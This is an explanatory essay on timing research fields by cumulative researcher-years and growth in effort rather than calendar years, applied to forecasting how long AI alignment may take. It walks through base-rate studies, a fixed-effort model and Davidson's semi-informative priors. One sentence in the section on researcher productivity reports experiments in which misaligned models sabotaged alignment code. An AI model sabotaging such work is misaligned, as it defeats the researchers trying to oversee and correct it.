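# Measuring how long fields take to mature in researcher-years and funding instead of calendar years

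## What field maturation means and how it has been timed

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and keep doing so as the systems grow more capable. Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, two alignment researchers who appear in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, both think the field has yet to face its hardest problem, overseeing systems smarter than humans.

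Nobody can tell from the problem itself how much longer alignment research will take, so people look at older fields. They usually argue, roughly, that difficult new fields have needed thirty or forty years to mature and alignment is a decade or two old, so it has somewhere between ten and thirty years to go. Forecasters call the thirty-to-forty-year figure a base rate, meaning how often, or how fast, something has happened in comparable past cases.

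Other comparisons are based on the size of the undertaking. Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), uses a scale of difficulty by Chris Olah, a colleague at the AI company Anthropic. It runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famous open question in computer science) to impossible. Hubinger thinks the evidence so far has not ruled out that alignment is a problem the size of Apollo. That is a claim about how much work remains, and converting it into years requires knowing how many people will do the work.

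### What counts as mature

A claim that a field took thirty years to mature is incomplete without a statement of which event marked its maturity. People use the word "mature" for at least three different events.

One definition of field maturation is social. A field becomes self-sustaining when it can attract money and expertise without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. Ben Snodin uses this definition in a study of ten technology fields. As a rough test, a field is not yet self-sustaining if it could still fade away after a single backer lost interest. Snodin judged that clean meat, which is meat grown from cells, was still this vulnerable in 2010, because the Dutch government, a major funder for years, had recently cut its support.

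Another kind of maturation is intellectual. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the framework that scientists in a settled field share. Researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field have no agreed concepts, theories and methods. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explainer on the work of the research group Dovetail, applies the term to alignment but adds that researchers broadly agree on which phenomena and problems they want a paradigm for. Governments have tried to strengthen that agreement. Singapore convened researchers in May 2026, which led to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It sets out the research problems the participants put first, though agreeing on problems does not mean agreeing on methods for solving them.

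A working solution, the event most people care about, can come long after a field has a self-sustaining research community. Snodin estimates that fusion power had such a community by about 1955, but more than seventy years later no fusion plant sells electricity.

The gap can be measured more carefully in medicine. In *Timelines of translational science*, McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017) counted the publications each year on the biological targets of 138 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2010 and 2014. For 102 of the drugs, the cumulative count followed an S-curve. On this curve they marked an "initiation" point, where the growth of the literature accelerated most, and an "established" point, where it slowed most. The median time from initiation was 25 years to the established point and 36 years to an approved drug. No drug in the sample was approved before research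 on its target had reached the established point.

The wait was longer still for cancer drugs. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017) found that the first approval came on average 14 years after the established point and 44 years after initiation. Both samples include only drugs that eventually existed, so they leave out lines of research that never produced one. The average wait across all attempts must therefore be longer.

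### Ten technology fields

The closest thing to a base rate for self-sustaining communities comes from a study Snodin did with Megan Kinniment while at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. They asked how academic fields that aim to develop a technology become self-sustaining. They looked for fields with a well-defined target technology, a clear end-point that would count as success, and a significant academic community. They also favoured recent fields and large ones, partly because data on large fields was easier to collect.

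Their ten fields were AI, fusion power, quantum computing, solid-state batteries, RNA vaccines, clean meat, DNA nanotechnology, genetic circuits (groups of genes designed to control a cell), atomically precise manufacturing (building objects atom by atom), and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (a programme for repairing the damage of ageing).

For each field, Kinniment and Snodin recorded whether each of 29 factors was present in each year, usually from 1920 to 2020. The factors included whether an early prototype existed, whether the technology had a prestigious advocate, whether the scientific establishment was pushing back against it, and whether at least about five interested researchers were in regular contact. They marked the funding factor "yes" once a field received more than $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from sources that accepted a real chance of failure. They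 usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, working mostly from Wikipedia and web searches.

They then set two dates. The origin year is when someone first deliberately explored the technology, rather than just having the idea. For DNA nanotechnology they chose 1982, when Ned Seeman published the field's founding paper. The establishment year is the first year the field was self-sustaining, which took more judgement to decide. In *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Snodin and Kinniment give their reasons for the eight fields that became self-sustaining.

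| Field | Establishment year | Main reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries publicly admitted having reactor programmes |
| AI | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop brought the researchers together |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Developers built the first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Two papers in one issue of *Nature* demonstrated the first designed circuits |
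| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | The US launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative, and several groups were at work |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Researchers found a way to avoid extreme inflammation |
| Clean meat | 2013 | A public event unveiled a prototype burger |

These events include technical results, government announcements, and, in one case, the introduction of a burger. Kinniment, who handled fusion, acknowledged being unsure about 1955, which is about halfway between the first false reports of controlled fusion in 1951 and full declassification in 1958. A field can also stop being established. Snodin allows that AI may have stopped being self-sustaining sometime between 1960 and 2000.

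The eight fields took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years to go from origin to establishment, with a median of 18. Genetic circuits were the quickest and clean meat the slowest. Atomically precise manufacturing and the anti-ageing programme had not become self-sustaining when Snodin wrote, although one had been going for 31 years and the other for 40.

Leaving out the two fields that had not yet become established would make fields seem to mature faster than they do. Snodin therefore also used a Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method for estimating waiting times when some have not ended, and got a mean of 31 years across all ten fields. The plain average of the eight completed times is 23.5 years. The higher figure depends heavily on clean meat, the only field in the set that became established after more than 26 years.

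The 63-year figure for clean meat depends on the start date. Snodin and Kinniment chose the 1950s because they believe Willem van Eelen began working on the idea then. Moving the start to 2005, when a roadmap for large-scale manufacturing appeared, cuts the figure to 8 years. The median of the eight fields then falls only from 18 to 16.5 years, but the average falls from 23.5 to under 17. "A bit under two decades" is therefore a fairly robust summary of these fields, but the slow end of the range depends heavily on whether van Eelen's early work counts as the start of clean meat.

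Snodin acknowledges three possible sources of bias. The same person scored a field's factors and chose its establishment year, which created a temptation to pick a year when several factors began to apply together. The choice of big technologies may have favoured slow fields. The two fields that never became established were ones the pair probably knew through futurist and effective altruist circles, where very ambitious technologies get more attention than elsewhere. Snodin says the times are not forecasts for a typical field.

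### What the ten fields can say about alignment

Applying the 18-year median to alignment anyway requires a start date. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), an online essay that compares alignment with older efforts, dates the field from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, so alignment should have matured in 2019. That may be close to when alignment research stopped depending on a few backers, but researchers had not solved alignment by then.

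Snodin and Kinniment timed the growth of research communities, so it is a mistake to use their number as the time needed to solve a technical problem. A community can flourish for decades around a problem it has not solved. Still, either event can help cause the other. RNA vaccine research, for example, became secure because two scientists spent about a decade solving a safety problem that had made the field look like a dead end.

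Alignment also fits the selection rule badly. Snodin and Kinniment wanted technologies for which success had a clear end-point, such as a fusion plant delivering power. Hubinger worries that people overseeing an AI system smarter than themselves have no reliable way to check whether its behaviour is acceptable. If so, they could believe they had finished the work of alignment when they had not.

Some of the findings carry over better than the durations do. All eight established fields had passed $1 million in funding before they became self-sustaining, some of them more than ten years before. The two fields that never became self-sustaining had also had that level of funding for a decade or more. All eight established fields had early prototypes by the year they were established, while the other two had none. Observational data on ten fields is weak evidence about causes, but it counts against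 the idea that a modest, steady budget is enough to make a field self-sustaining.

Snodin and Kinniment's study cannot show whether a large budget would have done better. It scored funding only as yes or no, so a field with $2 million a year got the same score as one with $2 billion a year. They had hoped to build a quantitative measure of when a field becomes self-sustaining, but funding data were very hard to obtain, so they relied on judgement instead. The resulting durations include almost no information about how much work was done in that time.

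### Years of very different sizes

A researcher-year is one person doing research full time for one year. Since many people split their time, analysts convert headcounts into full-time equivalents (FTEs). Two people who each spend half their working time on a field make one FTE, and over a year they supply one researcher-year. Analysts also need a rule for whom to include. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, for instance, counts anyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on AI safety, in proportion to the time they spend, and excludes people whose contribution is incidental.

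A field's cumulative effort is the total researcher-years, or inflation-adjusted money, spent on it since it began. An effort measure times a field by this total, while a calendar measure uses the years that have passed, whatever the field's size. The times in the list, which range from 5 to 63 years, are all calendar measures.

Suppose two fields are both 20 years old, but one has had 10 full-time researchers every year and the other 1,000. The small field has had 200 researcher-years of work and the large one 20,000. If both became self-sustaining this year, Snodin and Kinniment's method would give the same number for each. If neither had, an observer going by the calendar would call them equally overdue, even though the small field has had a hundredth of the work.

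*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives rough estimates, made with the help of AI models, of the effort behind two of the marks on Olah's scale. Rocketry, from the first theoretical work in 1903 to the end of Apollo, took 69 years and between 3.3 and 3.7 million person-years. Mathematicians have worked on P versus NP for 55 years and have put in perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 person-years. The calendar ages are fairly close, but the efforts differ by a factor of at least 500. That gap would still be large if the estimates were several times too high or too low.

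The ten technology fields show the same unevenness. DNA nanotechnology took 19 years, and for most of that time Seeman was, in Snodin's description, a lone champion slowly working out the experimental techniques. Fusion developed in a race between governments, each of which thought the others might be ahead. Averaging the two durations counts a year of work in Seeman's laboratory the same as a year of work in several national programmes.

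People disagree about how to measure the time a field takes to mature. Some would count total effort, because they think a field matures after a certain number of researcher-years or a certain amount of money, however many calendar years that takes. Others would count percentage growth in effort, so that going from 100 researcher-years to 200 advances a field about as far as going from 10,000 to 20,000. Others would keep calendar time, because some steps can't begin until earlier ones are finished, however many researchers there are.

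## The case for counting total researcher-years

People who count total researcher-years argue that a field progresses because researchers try ideas, run experiments and check each other's results. If everyone working on a hard problem stopped for twenty years, the field would be twenty years older but no closer to a solution, apart from anything it could borrow from other fields. By this measure, a field with only a handful of researchers has barely begun, even if its founding paper is old.

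On this view, calendar years are a fair measure of effort only when a field stays the same size. Company strategists use the technology S-curve, which plots a technology's progress against the research and development (R&D) behind it. In *Jumping the technology s-curve*, Asthana (1995) allows time to replace R&D on the horizontal axis only if R&D is constant. Young research fields rarely meet that condition because they start with a few people and grow if they survive.

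### A fixed amount of work

In the simplest version of the view, each problem takes a fixed amount of effort, E, measured in researcher-years. Write R(t) for the number of full-time researchers in year t. They solve the problem in the first year T for which

R(1) + R(2) + … + R(T) ≥ E

and until then they have no solution at all. Owen Cotton-Barratt set out this model in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, using resources of any kind in place of researcher-years. It is meant for questions that people need to answer only once and can't easily compare with earlier ones, such as how to build an economical fusion reactor. Giving every child a laptop is hard too, but it is a known task repeated many times, so planners can estimate the cost. "Maturation" in this model means delivering a working solution.

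Suppose two fields face problems that each need 5,000 researcher-years. One has 100 researchers every year and finishes in 50 years. The other starts with 20 and grows by 21% a year. If that growth is continuous, its total researcher-years after t years is 20 × (1.21^t − 1) / ln 1.21, which reaches 5,000 after a little over 20 years.

| Years since the start | Steady field: total researcher-years | Growing field: researchers | Growing field: total researcher-years |
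|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 52 | 167 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 135 | 601 |
| 15 | 1,500 | 349 | 1,726 |
| 20.4 | 2,040 | 973 | 5,000 |

Half of the growing field's effort falls in its last three and a half years. After ten years, 12% of the work is done. A straight-line extrapolation from there would predict another 73 years, but the field needs about ten. Using the steady field's 50 years as a base rate would also greatly overestimate the time needed.

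### Alignment's age in researcher-years

Counting from 2001, alignment was 25 years old in early 2026, when *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* appeared. The paper estimates that the field grows by roughly 20% a year. If it had grown at that rate throughout, half of all the work ever done on alignment would have been less than four years old, making the field younger in effort than its calendar age suggests.

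The author's estimates of the total so far range from about 3,600 to 27,000 researcher-years, with a midpoint of around 10,000. The author also has a gut feeling that alignment is 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding the laborious detailed work that AI might help with. With the midpoint, these percentages imply that E is between 50,000 and 100,000 researcher-years.

The essay then projects the total forward by five years. At 20% annual growth, the total becomes two and a half times as large, so a field that is 10% done would be 25% done. At 50% annual growth, the workforce becomes more than seven times as large, but the total only quadruples because most of the new people arrive late, so the field would go from 10% to 40% done. By the same arithmetic, alignment would be finished in about 13 years at 20% growth and seven and a half years at 50%.

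Fields can also be compared at the point where they had done equal amounts of work. The essay estimates that steam-engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years between about 1700 and 1900. The field passed 10,000 person-years in the 1880s, some 180 years after it began, while alignment reached that total in 25 years. So the effort measure doesn't always make alignment look young. Alignment has done a lot of work for its age compared with steam-engine safety, but it has hardly started compared with rocketry, which passed the same total around 1950 and still had millions of person-years to go before the end of Apollo. The author thinks alignment is less finished than steam-engine safety was at the same total and more finished than rocketry was, and concludes that E probably lies between the two.

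Counting effort also helps answer researchers who despair because years of work have not solved alignment. As late as 2022 the field had at most a few hundred full-time technical researchers, so modest progress is about what one should expect. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued similarly in *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He said that a few failed attempts at a problem are little evidence that it is really hard, since many such problems are solved after ten years of effort. He also suggested that a thousand people working full time for 20 years, or 20,000 researcher-years, might halve the risk from misaligned AI, though he called all the numbers in the interview "very made up".

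The small amount of work done on a problem is a good reason not to despair, but a weak reason for optimism. A reader commenting on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 essay on how much problems differ in difficulty, objected that effort without success is evidence that a problem is intractable. The same reader estimated the early technical work on alignment at 100,000 hours (20 researchers, each working 20 hours a week for five years), which is only about 50 researcher-years. Failure after that much work shows that the problem needs more than 50 researcher-years, but the same failure would be expected if it needed 5,000 or five million, or had no solution. Nobody knows how much progress a researcher-year normally produces, so there is no basis for saying that progress has been about as fast as a small workforce should manage.

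### Are all researcher-years worth the same?

Adding up researcher-years makes sense only if they are roughly interchangeable. In the steam-engine estimate, about two thirds of the total comes from boiler inspectors, who worked 10,000 to 20,000 person-years after 1855. All of thermodynamics, including the work of Carnot, Joule, Clausius and Kelvin, accounts for only 500 to 1,200. A year of Carnot's thinking counts the same as a year of checking boilers. A field could have most of its important ideas after a tenth of its total work, or still lack the idea it needs after nine tenths.

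A reader of *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* also pointed out that a person-year in the 2020s achieves more than one in the 1800s, because results spread faster and tools are better. The author agreed, but replied that the 10% guess rests mostly on the last five years of alignment research, so it already reflects modern productivity. That works for projecting alignment forward from its own record, but the comparison with steam engines still treats a year of work in 1850 as equal to one in 2025. AI assistance will probably widen this productivity gap, although the author expects it to help less in alignment than in other fields, because misaligned models have sabotaged alignment code in experiments and people will have to check the models' work closely.

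The worked example also ignores crowding. The growing field does most of its work when hundreds of people are active at once, and they may duplicate one another's work or have to wait for earlier steps to finish. A more general formula allows for this by adding up R(t)^λ instead of R(t), where the crowding exponent λ describes how the speed of progress changes with the number of researchers working at once. The sum is researcher-years when λ = 1, as in the fixed-effort model, and calendar years when λ = 0, because each year then adds 1 whatever the size of the field.

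Researchers also differ in ability, and the same reader noted that a few people in any field account for a disproportionate share of its influence. What they choose to work on may matter even more. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models someone who can spend resources to think up new approaches to a problem, each of which is either valid or flawed. Effort on a valid approach eventually succeeds, at a rate that depends on how hard the problem is, but 5,000 researcher-years spent on a flawed one would add nothing towards a solution. The solver can't see which approaches are flawed, so when nothing works, the cause could be a bad approach or a hard problem. Wu shows that the best policy is to alternate between trying new approaches and going back to abandoned ones.

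Some alignment researchers think their field is in roughly this position. They expect that controlling superintelligent AI will need a conceptual breakthrough, and that most current work won't contribute to it. If they are right, the relevant total is far below 10,000 researcher-years, and alignment is even younger than the usual totals suggest. This is a serious objection to those totals, but it doesn't justify going back to calendar years, because in Wu's model success still comes from effort, provided the effort goes into an approach that can work.

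### When nobody knows how much effort is needed

The main objection to the fixed-effort model is that nobody knows E. Cotton-Barratt writes that people often don't know the difficulty of problems like these even to within a factor of ten. The range for alignment, from steam-engine safety to Apollo, spans a factor of more than a hundred. E may also not exist. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of teleportation, which the laws of physics may forbid and which nobody knows how to start working on.

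Borrowing a value of E from another field is risky even if the two problems are equally hard to work on. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay in response to Olah's scale, describes how Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes in 1769 and allegedly drove it into a wall. Engineers could learn from a crash like that. The developers of a superintelligent AI might not get a second attempt, so they would have to do more of the work in advance.

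*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a 2024 essay on problems that pay off only once fully solved, explains why relying on a single best guess for E is misleading. Suppose the best guess for alignment is 30,000 researcher-years. Starting from 10,000, the field would reach 25,000 in five years at 20% growth and 40,000 at 50% growth. Treating the guess as exact would imply that faster growth turns certain failure into certain success, which is far too strong a conclusion to draw from a guess.

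People who count effort can reply that a rough range is enough. Cotton-Barratt suggests spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that E is as likely to lie between 20,000 and 40,000 as between 200,000 and 400,000. If researchers have spent z₀ without success, and E is at most y, the chance that they succeed by the time they have spent z₁ is

ln(z₁/z₀) / ln(y/z₀)

For alignment, take z₀ as 10,000 researcher-years and y as 3.5 million, about the size of the effort that ended with Apollo. The chance of a solution within five years then depends on what happens to the workforce:

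| Workforce over the next five years | Total after five years | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stops | 10,000 | 0% |
| Stays the same size | 19,000 | 11% |
| Grows 20% a year | 25,000 | 16% |
| Grows 50% a year | 40,000 | 24% |

These percentages are probably too high, because the formula gives some chance of success tomorrow and hardly anyone in the field thinks the answer is that close. The percentages also assume that enough work would eventually solve the problem, so anyone who doubts that should scale them all down. The comparison between the rows is much more reliable. Raising y to 35 million lowers every chance by the same proportion, and growing at 50% a year still gives about twice the chance of success as staying the same size. A forecast based only on calendar time would be the same for all four rows, including the one in which nobody is working.

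An error in E also changes the finishing date by fewer years when a field is growing. If the problem in the worked example turned out to need 50,000 researcher-years instead of 5,000, the steady field would need another 450 years and the growing field another 12, provided the growing field could keep expanding to about 9,600 researchers.

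## The case for counting percentage growth in effort

Another 100 researcher-years would double the total effort in a field that has had 100 so far, but would add only 1% in a field that has had 10,000. People who count percentage growth think the smaller field will usually get much further with the extra work, because its researchers are still finding the easy results. They would compare fields by how many times their cumulative effort has doubled, rather than by researcher-years or calendar years.

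Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic scale is already a step toward counting percentage growth, because it gives each doubling of effort the same chance of solving the problem. But it needs an upper limit on E, and any such limit is a guess. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson developed a method that needs no upper limit and can use base rates from fields timed in calendar years.

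Davidson estimated when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published the result. Here, a field matures when it delivers a working system, but the method would apply to other research goals too.

### Laplace's rule and the first trial

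Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, and each year heard only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. He asked how likely this person should think AGI is by the end of 2036.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for situations like this. He asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and began by giving every possible value of that chance equal weight. It follows that after n trials without a success, the chance that the next one succeeds is

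1 / (n + 2)

If each year of AI research is a trial, there had been 64 failures by 2020. The rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about 20% over the next 16 years.

The rule starts out so overconfident in 1956 that it will still be overconfident after 64 failures. Before any trials, n is 0 and the chance of success is one half, so the people at Dartmouth should have expected even odds of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Counting trials in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

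Davidson kept the trials but replaced the starting value of one half with a first-trial probability, 1/N, which he could set to match how hard such projects usually are. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. If N is 300, the yearly chance of success starts at 1 in 300 and falls to 1 in 364 after 64 failures. The total chance over the 16 years to 2036 is then 4.2%. The chance of having succeeded reaches 50% after N − 1 trials, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a median wait of 299 years.

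Davidson chose N by looking at several kinds of comparable cases. He listed 11 ambitious advances that scientific fields had achieved, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list contained only successes, he lowered the estimate to a 25% chance within 100 years, which corresponds to 1/300. AI Impacts' count of notable mathematical conjectures suggested about 1/170. He called all these arguments fairly weak and favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives answers for 2036 ranging from 1.5% to 8.9%.

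So the method still depends on base rates. In *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide, the research group Epoch AI notes that the choice of comparison cases makes a very big difference to the conclusions. Davidson's contribution to the question of calendar time and effort is how he used the base rate.

### Why a trial is a 1% increase

Calendar-year trials ignore the size of the field. Davidson tried making each researcher-year a trial instead, but rejected this because it gives strange results for a growing field that keeps failing. Suppose a field's total effort grows by 11% a year. Each year then adds trials equal to 11% of all the earlier ones, and the forecast chance of success in the coming year settles at about 10%, where it remains even after 1,000 years of failure.

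He instead defined a trial as a 1% increase in the field's total researcher-years. Going from 100 to 101 researcher-years is one trial, and so is going from 10,000 to 10,100. A field whose total grows at a steady rate has the same number of trials every year, about ten at 11% growth and 19 at 21%.

The justification comes from a formula that economists use to describe research:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

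A is the level the field has reached, for instance how good its technology is, and dA/dt is how fast A rises, so the left-hand side is A's percentage growth rate. I is the number of researchers at work, and θ is a constant for how productive research in the field is. λ is the crowding exponent, as before, and β is the depletion exponent. When β is above 0, each further percentage gain takes more work than the one before, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

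Davidson used a version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, dA/dt = δLA^φ, where L is the number of researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives the formula above, with δ for θ, L for I, λ = 1 and β = 1 − φ.

The main evidence that β is above 0 is that, during the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate. If β had been 0, the extra researchers should have made the growth rate climb. Estimates of how far β is above 0 differ from field to field, as do estimates of λ, which may not be 1.

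With λ equal to 1, a little algebra connects progress to cumulative effort. Rearranging the formula gives

A^(β−1) dA = θI dt

Adding up both sides from the beginning of the field gives A^β/β = θZ, where Z is the total number of researcher-years so far. Solving for A gives

A = (βθZ)^(1/β)

Since θ and β are constants, A depends only on Z. Raising Z by 1% multiplies A by 1.01^(1/β), whether Z was 100 or 10 million. If β is 1, then 1% more cumulative effort brings 1% more progress. If β is 0.5 it brings 2.01%, and if β is 3 it brings about 0.33%.

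The argument's last assumption is that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Davidson assumed this partly because he was unsure, by several factors of ten, how much progress AGI required, so he had no reason to favour one part of the scale over another. The assumption also matched his impression that impressive breakthroughs don't become more frequent with each successive 1%.

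None of this contradicts the fixed-effort model. According to the formula, reaching a given level of A takes a fixed number of researcher-years, E. Anyone who knew θ, β and the level alignment had to reach could calculate E and would not need percentages. Counting percentage growth is a way to compare fields and make forecasts when nobody knows E.

The algebra assumes that a field starts from nothing, but most new fields inherit useful knowledge from older ones. This knowledge works like researcher-years done before the field began. A young field that inherits a lot gains less from a 1% increase in its own effort than the formula implies, because its own effort accounts for only part of its progress so far.

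### Correcting for typical growth

This approach still requires a value for the chance of success per 1% increase in effort. Records of how many researcher-years earlier fields needed would be a natural source, but Davidson derived the value from his calendar estimate.

Calendar base rates already reflect some growth in effort, because the fields they are drawn from added researchers as they matured. Giving AI credit for all of its growth would count the ordinary part twice. Davidson therefore set the chance per trial so that a field growing at a typical rate gets exactly the same answer as it would from the calendar base rate, and only unusually fast or slow growth changes the result.

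For the typical rate he used 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in US research and development from 1930 to 2014. Call the progress that a field makes in a year of 4.3% growth one typical year. A field whose cumulative effort grows at rate g gets through

k = ln(1 + g) / ln(1.043)

typical years in each calendar year. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 becomes

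16k / (299 + 80k)

where 16 is the number of years from 2020 to 2036 and 80 is the number from 1956 to 2036. This reproduces Davidson's results to within about a tenth of a percentage point:

| Growth in AI researcher-years | Typical years per calendar year | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance if typical growth is 8.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used (calendar years only) | 1 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 3% | 0.7 | 3.2% | 1.8% |
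| 7% | 1.6 | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 11% | 2.5 | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| 16% | 3.5 | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| 21% | 4.5 | 11% | 7.6% |

Davidson preferred a growth rate of 11% for AI, based on the growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over 20 years, though other measures of the field's growth ranged from 3% to 21%. At 11%, counting effort instead of calendar years nearly doubled his estimate.

Raising the growth rate sevenfold, from 3% to 21%, raises the chance only about three and a half times, because a faster-growing field also had more failed trials before 2020. However fast the field grows, this formula never gives a chance above 20%, the figure from Laplace's original rule.

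These numbers illustrate a method from 2021 and are not a current forecast of AGI. Davidson used data up to 2020 and deliberately left out all evidence about what AI systems could do or how quickly they were improving. He meant the results as a starting point for people to revise using that evidence.

### Alignment in typical years

Suppose alignment's cumulative effort grows by 21% a year, close to the rate of roughly 20% in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* Then

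ln 1.21 / ln 1.043 = 0.1906 / 0.0421 ≈ 4.5

and each calendar year counts as about four and a half typical years. Alignment would get through 30 typical years of progress in less than seven.

This conversion shortens the expected wait for anyone who thinks alignment needs another few decades, but it also applies to the past. At 4.5 typical years per calendar year, alignment's first 25 years come to about 113 typical years. If difficult fields usually mature after thirty or forty typical years, alignment should have matured before 2010. Counting percentage growth therefore makes the field look old, although it looked young beside rocketry when measured in researcher-years. Anyone who uses the 4.5 figure to argue that the remaining wait is short must also accept that the lack of a solution so far is a worse sign than it seemed.

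Davidson's method puts the two effects together. Say the base rate gives a typical field an even chance of a working solution within 30 years. For a field that is 25 years old and doesn't have one, the chance of getting there in the next ten years is

10k / (30 + 35k)

The chance is 15% at typical growth and 24% at 21% growth, so going through typical years four and a half times as fast raises it by only a little more than half.

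The 4.5 also depends on which growth rate counts as typical. The 4.3% covers all of American research and development, much of it in large, established fields. Davidson allowed that a total like this could combine a few big fields growing at 1% with many small ones growing at 8%. He therefore also tried 8.6%, which is near the top of the range for individual fields in his source. At that rate, a year of alignment counts as only 2.3 typical years. New fields can grow faster still, partly because they start with almost nobody when they are defined narrowly. If the fields behind a base rate had also grown by 21% a year, one year of alignment would count as one of theirs, and no correction would be needed.

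The ten technology fields that Snodin and Kinniment timed were all new at the start of the measured period, so 4.3% is probably too low a growth rate for them. Dividing their 18-year median by 4.5 would shorten the estimate for alignment to account for growth that those fields may also have had.

Crowding matters less here than for a raw total of researcher-years. With steady growth, a λ of 0.5 halves the progress from both 21% growth and 4.3% growth, so the ratio is still 4.5. Davidson noted that allowing for crowding wouldn't change his results either. The exception is a λ of 0, where only calendar time counts. β also cancels out of the ratio if it is the same in both fields. If alignment's β were twice the typical value, the ratio would fall from 4.5 to about 2.3.

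### When growth isn't steady

The conversion assumes that a field has grown at a constant rate for long enough that its workforce and its cumulative effort grow by the same percentage each year. Davidson held AI's growth constant from 1956 to 2036 for simplicity, and thought slower growth in the past wouldn't change his results much.

For alignment, the assumption could matter a lot. If a field that had always grown by 21% a year stopped growing but kept all its researchers, its next ten years would count as about 25 typical years instead of 45. If a field that had always grown by 4.3% a year suddenly began growing by 21%, its next ten years would count as only about 19 typical years, because the new recruits would take time to make up much of the total.

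No field can grow exponentially forever, since it would eventually need more researchers than there are people. Once the workforce levels off, each further 1% of cumulative effort takes longer than the last. In one of Davidson's examples, AI research grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays the same size. Counted by percentage growth, 5,000 years of effort amount to fewer than 300 typical years, and there is still a 52% chance that nobody has built AGI by the end of them. With calendar years as trials, that chance is 6%.

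The beginning of a field causes the opposite problem, because cumulative effort starts near zero and the first few researchers produce enormous percentage increases. Going from 100 researcher-years to 10,000 takes about 109 typical years, but going from 1 to 10,000 takes 219. Two people could agree about all alignment research since 2001 and still disagree by a factor of two about the field's age, because one of them counts more of the earlier work in related fields. Davidson avoided an infinite number of trials at AI's starting point in 1956 by assuming that some relevant research had come before. The exact amount of earlier research makes little difference to a forecast for a field as old and large as AI, but it can completely change the answer for a small field.

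### Objections from reviewers

Robin Hanson, an economist who reviewed the work before publication, opened his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by contrasting mathematical papers that state their assumptions at the start with those that scatter them throughout. This matters for the researcher-year estimate because it depends on several separate choices. Davidson's central figure of 7.9% falls to 5.1% if typical growth is 8.6%, and to 5.8% if each failure counts twice as heavily against success. It rises to 10% if the trials start in 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. Davidson published these alternatives and a calculator for trying others, but they don't establish which choices are right.

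A deeper objection is that research trials don't all have the same chance of success. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, however lucky they were, because too much other work had to come first. A major breakthrough should also change the odds for later work. Davidson agreed that the assumption of a constant chance was unrealistic, and discussed it at length in his reply to two other reviewers, Alan Hajek and Jeremy Strasser.

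One of his answers was to start the trials later, say in 1966, so that the hopeless early years don't count. He admitted that this only partly fixed the problem, since the real chance would rise gradually rather than jump from zero. He also built a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and adjusted it to give the same chance of success within 100 years as the simple version. With ten steps, the yearly chance started much lower and overtook that of the simple version after about 50 years, by which time the two versions were within a factor of two of each other. He argued that his results came from the inputs, such as the first-trial probability and the growth rates, and he expected any other reasonable distribution with the same inputs to change the answer for 2036 by less than a factor of two.

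The simple and step-by-step versions agree because Davidson's forecaster doesn't know how many steps are left. They know only that AGI doesn't exist yet, so a single step might remain. Knowing more can change the result a lot. Using Laplace's rule, Davidson showed that if AGI still required three independent achievements, and researchers had been failing at each since 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 would drop from 20% to 0.8%. Some alignment researchers believe they can name several unsolved problems that all need solutions. If they are right, and the problems are independent, a forecast based only on percentage growth is too optimistic.

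Another worry is that a method built on so little evidence could make anything look achievable. Davidson considered the example of turning lead into gold by alchemy, and replied that a forecaster would use different inputs, with a much earlier start, more weight on the goal being impossible, and very few people now working on it. Defining trials by effort helps here, because a neglected project gets hardly any new ones. But his reply also shows that the forecast depends heavily on its inputs. A growing field gets many trials whether or not its problem has a solution.

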